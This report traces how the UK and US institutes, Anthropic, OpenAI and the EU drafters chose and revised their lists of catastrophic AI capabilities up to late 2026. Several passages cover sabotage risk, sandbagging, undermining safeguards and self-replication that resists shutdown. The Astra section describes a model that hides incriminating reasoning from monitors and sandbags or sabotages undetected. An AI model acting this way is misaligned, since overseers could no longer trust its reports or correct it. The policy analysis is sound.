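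On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* promised that the institute would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse. This added most of the digital risks from the 2023 annex. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Of the two, only bias had been on the original list of evaluation areas.

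In a letter to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the change. He wrote that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and that the change matched what the public expected of such a body. His department would address bias through other programmes, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination. He kept loss of control on the grounds that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

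Critics doubted that the other programmes would address the harms the institute had dropped. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether any plan to address them remained, and pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

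Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Hogarth's account is hard to reconcile with the institute's 2023 remit, or with Rishi Sunak's promise as prime minister that it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

The cut was narrower than the announcement suggested. The AI Security Institute dropped bias but continued much of its other work on societal impacts. *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, lists six areas of risk. Cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems fit the new name, while "societal resilience" and "human influence" cover much of the older work. Staff have since studied how people use AI to research politics, and in June 2026 they published a test of whether AI systems say they are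 AI when a user asks. The institute also cites chatbots that have influenced young people towards self-harm as a reason for its work on resilience.

### Washington after the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House said the order had burdened companies with unnecessary requirements, and Trump called for AI free of "ideological bias". The weapons categories, which neither complaint addressed, remained in use.

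In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US AI Safety Institute, which had opened within NIST in 2023, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick argued that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but CAISI's remit still focuses on national security. It covers "demonstrable risks", and the examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not evasion of human control. It also covers the search for hidden flaws and foreign influence in rival countries' models. The word "demonstrable" favours risks for which evidence already exists.

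A month later, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk, but kept evaluations for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons. The previous administration had also focused on these two categories, though the two administrations agreed on little else about AI.

The most recent order, Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is narrower still. A model counts as a "covered frontier model" based on a classified test of its cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company may then give the government 30 days of access to the model before releasing it to other trusted partners. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement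 last month* (2026). A model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify, though CAISI could still examine it.

The National Security Agency leads the work on the classified test. The Congressional Research Service does not name NIST, CAISI's parent agency, among the bodies assigned to that work, and lists NIST only for a separate framework under which companies disclose their models. The service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the government draws the criteria too narrowly. It describes a shift from AI safety to AI security since the 2023 order.

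Gupta and Reddie think the deeper weakness is that the US government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so each new administration could renegotiate the rules as industrial policy. Their main example is a January 2025 rule on exports of chips and AI models. Within four months, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy but not addressing the weapons risks that had prompted it.

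Governments can also act by means other than lists. The administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, a far stronger step than the voluntary review in its own order.

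## Anthropic's list from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, two months after signing the White House commitments. By July 2026 it had issued eight revisions. The company logs its changes and usually gives reasons, so outsiders can see what it added and removed. It has removed autonomous replication, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyber operations from its list of dangerous capabilities, and added AI research and sabotage by its own models.

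### The first thresholds

Version 1.0 required stronger safeguards for a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed even low-level autonomy. The autonomy threshold concerned "autonomous replication and adaptation", which closely resembles the self-proliferation entry in the May 2023 list of nine capabilities. This threshold was partly a placeholder. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted "some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats".

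In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic demoted replication to a "checkpoint". A model that reached it would prompt further testing and faster work on safeguards, but would no longer trigger the safeguards automatically. The company had decided that replication, at the level it first had in mind, was not severe enough to require the stronger safeguards. Nothing in its explanation suggests that replication had been too hard to test. The checkpoint itself became a test of general software skill, measured by whether a model could do a wide range of programming tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

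The same version added a threshold for AI research and development. Anthropic gave two reasons. A model that sped up AI research could bring advances faster than anyone could evaluate them, and it might also be an early sign that models could automate research in other fields.

Version 2.0 also dropped tests fixed in advance, because they might miss a new risk or indicate danger too early. Anthropic would instead have to argue that each model was far enough from every threshold. Anthropic's log of updates (2026) lists several small lapses found in a review of the policy's first year: one round of testing finished three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance, and staff had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks written into the policy. The company judged that these lapses had posed little risk.

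Version 2.1 (March 2025) split both headings into a lower and a higher threshold, to show which capabilities would need protections beyond the next level of safeguards. For CBRN weapons, the lower threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. The new, higher one was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. For AI research, the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher one was the ability to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of AI capabilities. Version 2.2, two months later, changed only which insiders the company's security had to withstand.

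In 2025, Anthropic discussed two other capabilities without setting thresholds for them. It placed cyber operations under "ongoing assessment" because it could not yet say what level would be dangerous or what safeguards would be needed, and because the same skills might help defenders. It mentioned persuasion in a footnote, as a risk it did not understand well enough to make commitments about. It had based its priorities on commissioned research, public research, expert forecasts, internal discussion, and conversations with specialists and other AI companies. Such a process tends to favour dangers that experts and competitors already talk about, as the salience hypothesis predicts, although commissioned research can also reveal unfamiliar ones.

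### Ruling out an automated researcher

If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic had to write a case identifying the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed it was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

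A model that fails at a day's programming is clearly not ready to replace a researcher. Once a model passes, the company has to ask people what they think, because the test doesn't measure whether the model can also choose problems, notice when a result is wrong and keep a project going for months, as a researcher must.

Anthropic responded by publishing a Sabotage Risk Report on Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It therefore did much of what the threshold would have required, without having to determine whether the model had crossed it.

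The company's first general Risk Report, also from February, argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, even though METR had seen material the public had not. METR (2026) also treated a survey of Anthropic's staff as weak evidence. These criticisms of the argument don't show that the risk was high.

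Two weeks after the February 10 announcement, version 3.0 removed the entry-level researcher threshold. A critic could say that Anthropic dropped the threshold once it could no longer prove that its models hadn't crossed it. But version 3.0 kept the underlying concern by giving sabotage its own entry. In the notes to version 2.2, Anthropic had written that the danger at AI R&D-4 came mainly from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company.

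### The four rows of version 3.4

Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite that set out the list as a table of four thresholds. Anthropic has since reworded the thresholds but not added any. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and no later version had appeared by mid-November.

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | It can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keep or improve existing safeguards, including classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges), access controls and security |
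| Novel chemical and biological weapons | It can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Extend those safeguards to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detection and response |
| Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings | People rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on its abilities and tendencies, on monitoring, and on the overall risk |
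| Automated research in key domains | It can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Log and monitor all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, and submit its findings to outside review |

Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons in version 3.0, changing "CBRN" to "chemical/biological". It does not explain the cut in its change log. It may have dropped radiological weapons because the harm they could do isn't severe enough. In version 3.0, Anthropic defines catastrophic risk as something like an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems, and a dirty bomb would cause neither. That would not explain dropping nuclear weapons, which could cause either. Perhaps the company thinks the main obstacle to building one is getting the material, which a chatbot can't supply, but that is a guess. The cut fits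 poorly with the precedent hypothesis, because no other danger on the original list had such a long history of treaties, inspectors and dedicated agencies.

Anthropic changed the entry on novel weapons in version 3.3, in May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern". The earlier text described help for expert-backed teams in making weapons far worse than COVID-19. The new text lowers the threshold to weapons comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but it uses a more exact test of whether the model replaces a scarce expert. It also compares the model's help with a fixed baseline, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, to guard against risk creep.

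The safeguards behind a listed threshold can fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's second Risk Report, describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed. The company revised its earlier rating of the risk from known weapons upward and raised its rating for misaligned systems from "very low" to "low".

The misalignment threshold is unusual because it depends partly on how people use a model. No single test can settle it, so a list limited to risks with a usable score would leave it out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses the threshold through eight claims, the first being that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Many of the supporting conclusions are verbal estimates such as "somewhat unlikely". The company acknowledges, as one limitation, that its models may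 recognise tests more often than it believes.

### "More tractable to assess"

In its automated research threshold, Anthropic lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples of fields where sudden progress could threaten international security. For now, it tests only for AI research. It says this field probably suits the current strengths of AI systems and is "more tractable to assess" than the others. It adds that faster AI research could by itself bring on all the other threats very quickly.

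This is unusually direct evidence for the measurability hypothesis, because the company gives ease of testing as a reason. But the company used ease of testing only to choose which part of a listed risk to examine first, and the point about speeding up other threats would justify the same choice. As a result, a model could become very good at designing weapons or robots without the tests for this threshold detecting it.

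A threshold for AI research was also harder to define than Anthropic had hoped. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". That could mean doubling either the productivity of researchers or the growth of AI capabilities. In version 3.1, in April 2026, Anthropic said it meant the latter.

Doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress. In the policy's example of doubled progress, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years would produce an 81-fold gain, so progress has doubled if a single year produces about that much.

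Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if the pace of progress has doubled or is expected to double, automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase, and the trend is likely to lead to still greater acceleration. The company compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.

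The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which progress holds steady only because AI tools make up for a slowdown elsewhere, such as a shortage of chips. AI might then be doing perhaps half of the work while the overall trend looked ordinary. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue at the same pace. It said the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had "proven difficult to operationalize". The choice makes sense if the danger is runaway growth, but it is less reassuring if people could lose track of research that machines are doing, since that could happen at any speed.

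By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the results to distinguish between them. The company estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR used the unredacted report to calculate a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

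A separate estimate by METR was no more precise. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were growing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI probably accounted for most of the increase in pace. Outsiders can't easily narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

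On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on an expected doubling. Acting on a forecast is sensible when benchmark scores arrive months after the research behind them. But the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

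Meeting the threshold has some consequences. If a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed it and the public version leaves out important evidence, at least one outside reviewer must read a nearly complete version and publish comments. Anthropic also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff or models. It is unclear whether the review requirement already applies, because it depends on a particular model crossing the threshold and the November decision was about future models.

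### Cyber capability without a threshold

In 2025, Anthropic was watching for models that could greatly enhance or automate destructive cyberattacks, for instance by finding and combining unknown security flaws. It promised to test for this before or after release and to consult specialists. It also considered limiting who could use such a model or releasing it in stages. Version 3.0 contained no cyber threshold.

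Six weeks later, in April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not generally release Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It gave selected companies and organisations access for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. This was almost exactly what the older text had suggested, but none of the four thresholds required it.

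In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that the company still leaves cyber out of its core threat models. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. Most cyberattacks would indeed fall well short of the policy's definition of catastrophe. OpenAI, by contrast, has a cyber scale and placed its Astra model at the highest level.

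Neither difficulty of measurement nor lack of precedent explains why Anthropic left cyberattacks off its list. A tester can set up a computer system and see whether a model breaks into it, which is far simpler than judging whether AI has doubled the pace of research. Cyberattacks have also been central to government lists. Anthropic plainly took the danger seriously, so the list alone gives a poor picture of what the company guards against. The drawback of handling cyberattacks outside the list is that Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without crossing any published line.

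### The charge of weakened commitments

Version 3.0 also loosened the company's obligations under the list by dropping the original pledge to pause. Semafor, a news site, quoted an executive explaining that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

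GovAI accepts part of the defence because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also values the new Risk Reports, though they still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. Version 3.2 added a partial check by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, to request an outside review of any Risk Report. Mowshowitz points out that the Trust did not request one for the August report, although METR reviewed the section on AI research.

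Anthropic retained some promises to delay, but they cover few situations. One applies if the company has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Under the other, if every competitor at that level can make a strong case that its own models are safe, Anthropic will delay until its precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies if several rivals are close behind and one of them is careless. The temptation to cut corners would be greatest in that situation, which is also the easiest to imagine because several companies are releasing models of similar strength.

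In version 3.1 of the policy, Anthropic specified that it could still pause even when not required to. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei argues there that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development. Pausing is costly for a company that sells access to its models, which counts against the idea that Anthropic gave up its pledge so that it would never have to stop. But the pause covers general release, while the original pledge also covered training.

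## OpenAI's list and its five tests for inclusion

OpenAI published its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's first policy. In April 2025 it revised its list of dangerous capabilities and stated five criteria a capability must meet to be included. One is that OpenAI can measure the capability. The measurability hypothesis is therefore partly written policy at OpenAI, although the company applies the criteria more loosely to some dangers than to others.

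### Four categories and a search for others

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) named four tracked categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Autonomy included self-replication and AI research, and persuasion included deception. OpenAI planned to rate each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in every category. In cybersecurity, a Medium model might halve the time a skilled attacker needs for key tasks, while a Critical one could find and exploit unknown flaws in any software without human help.

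Each model would get one rating without safeguards and another with them. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored High or lower. The company called its levels speculative.

OpenAI said it looked for the minimal set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to involve. It defined a catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or severe harm or death to "many individuals". It also wanted a short list so that specialists in each field could build the tests and protections. The list's four categories are very few for such a broad aim, and OpenAI conceded that it was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

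OpenAI (2023) set up a process for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk missing from its list. Its Preparedness team was responsible for watching research and observed misuse for signs of them. If the team found one, it would write a case for adding it, with proposed wording and the evidence for and against. The case would go to the Safety Advisory Group and then to the company's leaders, whom the board could overrule. The team also had to send a monthly report to the advisory group, the leaders and the board.

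It is hard to tell whether this process found anything, because OpenAI does not appear to have published any of the monthly reports or a case for a new category. Its 2025 version includes two areas that did not have their own headings in 2023, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and undermining safeguards. But OpenAI does not credit the process with either, and the nine capabilities listed in May 2023 had already included similar behavior under deception and situational awareness.

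The 2025 version no longer mentions the process, and its change log doesn't record the removal. Mowshowitz warned at the time, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, that the log was incomplete. OpenAI instead describes a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. This assessment could still identify a new danger, but the framework no longer assigns a particular team to look for one.

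### The five criteria

Under version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, OpenAI will track a capability if the risk it creates meets all five criteria. OpenAI notes that Meta's framework influenced these criteria.

The risk must be **plausible**, meaning that OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. This excludes a general worry that a smarter model might be dangerous in some unspecified way.

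**Measurable** means that OpenAI must be able to build or adopt tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". This is stricter than the standard for the nine capabilities, several of which nobody could yet test for in 2023. The requirement doesn't depend on how large or likely the harm is, so a very serious danger can fail it.

**Severe.** The capability must have a plausible threat model that ends in harm above OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. For deaths and injuries, the 2023 version said "many individuals" without giving a number. OpenAI says it set the threshold high on purpose and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. This test overlaps heavily with the plausibility test, since both require a believable path to severe harm.

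The outcome must be **net new**, meaning that nobody could have brought it about with the tools of 2021, at least on that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker. For example, criminals were breaking into company networks long before 2021, but an amateur could not have attacked hundreds of well-defended companies at once for the price of a subscription.

Because the date is fixed, a danger cannot drop off the list just because competitors' models have made it common. But OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and conclude that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. It would also have to remain more protective than the other company.

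**Instantaneous or irremediable.** People must feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or have no feasible way to prevent it afterward. A released pathogen could meet either condition.

The fifth test excludes some harms large enough to count as severe. Suppose a popular model's bad advice about drug doses kills 50 people a week worldwide. After a year the total is 2,600, which passes OpenAI's threshold for severity. But the deaths build up gradually, and the company could stop them by retraining the model once somebody noticed the pattern. The harm would therefore probably fail the test and be left to ordinary product safety, like the missed eviction deadlines.

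### Three tracked categories and five research categories

Three categories passed the five tests. OpenAI gave each a High threshold, for capabilities that significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, for capabilities that create a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent".

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or carries out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
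| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | Develops working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Performs as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

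Within this short list, OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and also uses them as indicators for chemical weapons, because biological weapons could do more damage.

OpenAI also moved some thresholds when it rewrote them in 2025. In 2023, a model that let anyone make a known weapon would have been Critical, but the 2025 Critical level for weapons requires a new agent or full automation. For AI research, the 2023 example of a Critical model could independently find and confirm a way to double computing efficiency. The 2025 threshold of a sustained fivefold speed-up is much more demanding.

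Self-improvement differs from the other capabilities on the list because OpenAI barely describes a causal path from it to harm. OpenAI calls it a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk, but says only that rapid progress could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". OpenAI's better argument, which Anthropic also makes, is that faster research could create new risks before oversight can keep up.

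The company was stricter with five other areas, which it made "research categories":

- long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long plan, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
- sandbagging
- autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning the ability to survive, copy itself, gain resources and resist shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for instance by hiding weaknesses in the code that implements them
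- nuclear and radiological weapons

For these areas, OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests, and to publish summaries "where feasible". It sets no thresholds, so no level of capability in them automatically stops a release. Some need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others matter mostly because they could defeat the safeguards for the tracked categories. For example, a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, could make a test for weapons knowledge useless.

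OpenAI had already been tracking nuclear and radiological weapons, so it had to explain why it demoted them. Basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to build one is classified, and a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI concluded that nobody could fully study the risk outside a classified setting. The harm from nuclear weapons is plainly severe enough to qualify, but decades of laws and controls, if anything, worked against listing them, because the secrecy that keeps information from terrorists also keeps it from testers. Anthropic may have dropped the same weapons in 2026 for a similar reason, but it gave no explanation and may have reasoned differently.

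OpenAI's explanation covers radiological weapons poorly. OpenAI says that they pose a distinct risk and that it will prioritize nuclear risks, which are likely to be much more severe. But a dirty bomb doesn't require fissile material or a secret design, so the main barriers OpenAI describes don't apply to it. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about both kinds of weapon, and tests whether they do.

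Of the capabilities OpenAI downgraded, replication dropped the most. In 2023, a model that could survive and copy itself in the wild with minimal instruction would have been rated Critical, and OpenAI could not have developed it further without strong safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI said that the threat models were not yet mature enough for a tracked category. If a model gains this capability, OpenAI now suggests making replication a tracked category, so the rule would be written after the danger appears. Anthropic had demoted replication six months before OpenAI did, but on grounds of severity.

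The loss is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI defines the research category to exclude anything that relies on a tracked capability. A model that hacks its way out of the company's computers would come under cybersecurity. That leaves cases like a model that earns money through fraud and rents its own servers. Still, OpenAI put self-improvement on the main list with a vague account of the eventual harm, and did not make the same allowance for replication.

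### The end of Low and Medium

OpenAI also cut its four levels to two. It said that Low and Medium had played no operational role in its work, which is true in the sense that moving from one to the other never required OpenAI to do anything.

Medium had also, however, been the level to which safeguards had to bring a more dangerous model before OpenAI could release it. Version 2 instead requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more to the judgement of the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders. The lower ratings also showed outsiders that a danger was growing. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) points out that recent models had already reached Medium for persuasion, the category that OpenAI removed in the same revision. Readers can still compare scores on individual tests, but they no longer get a simple signal that a category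 has moved halfway to High.

In return, OpenAI dropped its plan to check safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the protected model, an approach it now calls "flawed". A model that refuses every test question would look safe, even if a determined attacker could get the same answers by rephrasing the questions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises separate reports on what a model can do and how well each protection works, which is a better way to find such a weakness.

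### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for its next major model, Astra.

In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It had set no standard for safeguards at that level, only a requirement to halt further development until it had one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on version 2, had pointed out this gap.

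OpenAI wrote stricter security rules and paused the Astra work that did not yet meet them. Some training and testing continued under the new rules, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). This arguably fits the 2025 wording, under which the halt applies only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. But it also meant OpenAI was deciding which safeguards were adequate while its most valuable new model was delayed.

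OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the main evidence for the final rating. Staff experts gave Astra standard tools and the source code of a widely used browser, and asked it to break in. They supervised it for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it developed an attack within 12 hours that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

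Astra got 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects the model had seen some of the answers in training. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from a later year and used that. OpenAI built a second version of the test from recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

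Irregular, a security company, tested Astra separately. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra also found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI describes only two such targets in detail. OpenAI could therefore have argued for a lower rating, but it chose the more cautious reading.

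The 2025 wording also made this rating easier to reach. The 2023 version required working attacks "across all software projects", which Astra's results do not come close to showing. Under both versions, a model could also qualify by planning and executing a new kind of attack from a broad goal.

OpenAI released Astra at the beginning of September, and Fortune (2026) described it as the first model the company had rated Critical for cybersecurity risk. Under the 2023 rule, safeguards would have had to lower its score two levels, to Medium, before release. Under version 2, the company's leaders had to judge the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The company also limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and added monitoring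 to catch the model taking unauthorised actions.

The system card also reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could sandbag, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. These findings belong to two of the research categories, which have no thresholds. They matter under version 2 mainly because Astra is dangerous in a tracked category, whose safeguards have to withstand a model that behaves this way. OpenAI stresses that it found this behaviour largely by asking the model for it, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

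### The promised rewrite and the disputed team

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On August 18 it said it needed a broader approach and would revise the framework, citing the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's view that the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

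The revision, as OpenAI described it, is more about when safeguards apply than which dangers are listed. The company wants one set of rules for training and release, and it had already begun to monitor training runs and tests involving tool use for models at least as capable as Sol. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. The August announcement proposes no new category, but one could still be added, since OpenAI wants the framework to reflect "the capabilities of future models".

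OpenAI had not published a new version of the framework by early December 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on November 18, describes the company's protections during research, internal use and public release. It is organised by these stages rather than by type of danger, and it doesn't replace the list. The three tracked categories from April 2025 therefore remain in force, more than a year after OpenAI promised to review the framework at least annually.

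The day before the August announcement, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its responsibilities among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied the report, which the newspaper has not withdrawn. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

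In both accounts, different people are responsible for different subjects, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. This may matter little for the listed dangers, because each has a specialist in charge and the specialists share a boss. But the three subjects OpenAI named are exactly its three tracked categories. In 2023 the Preparedness team was also supposed to look for dangers not yet on the list, and OpenAI did not name anyone in its reply who does that now.

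## How European and American state law fixed the categories

OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their own lists at any time, but in the second half of 2025 the European Union, California and New York adopted lists that the companies cannot change. All three cover CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The European list began as the broadest, and its drafters published enough during drafting to show what they removed and when.

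The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effect must be able to spread at scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries such risks.

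The Act leaves the list to a code of practice. Companies don't have to sign the code, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft the code, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

### The European list, draft by draft

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
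|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required, as "loss of human oversight" | Required | Required |
| Automated AI research | Required | Part of loss of oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Required | Required if large-scale and harmful | Required | Required |
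| Discrimination | Required if large-scale and illegal | Required if large-scale and illegal | Optional | An example to draw on when looking for other risks |
| Privacy | Optional | To be considered | Optional | An example to draw on |
| Child sexual abuse images and intimate images made without consent | Open question | To be considered | Optional | An example to draw on |

The first draft's entry on manipulation was broad enough to include loss of trust in the media and a narrowing of what people know, both of which can happen without anyone intending harm. The drafters also asked for comments on what should make a risk systemic and which other risks belonged on the main list.

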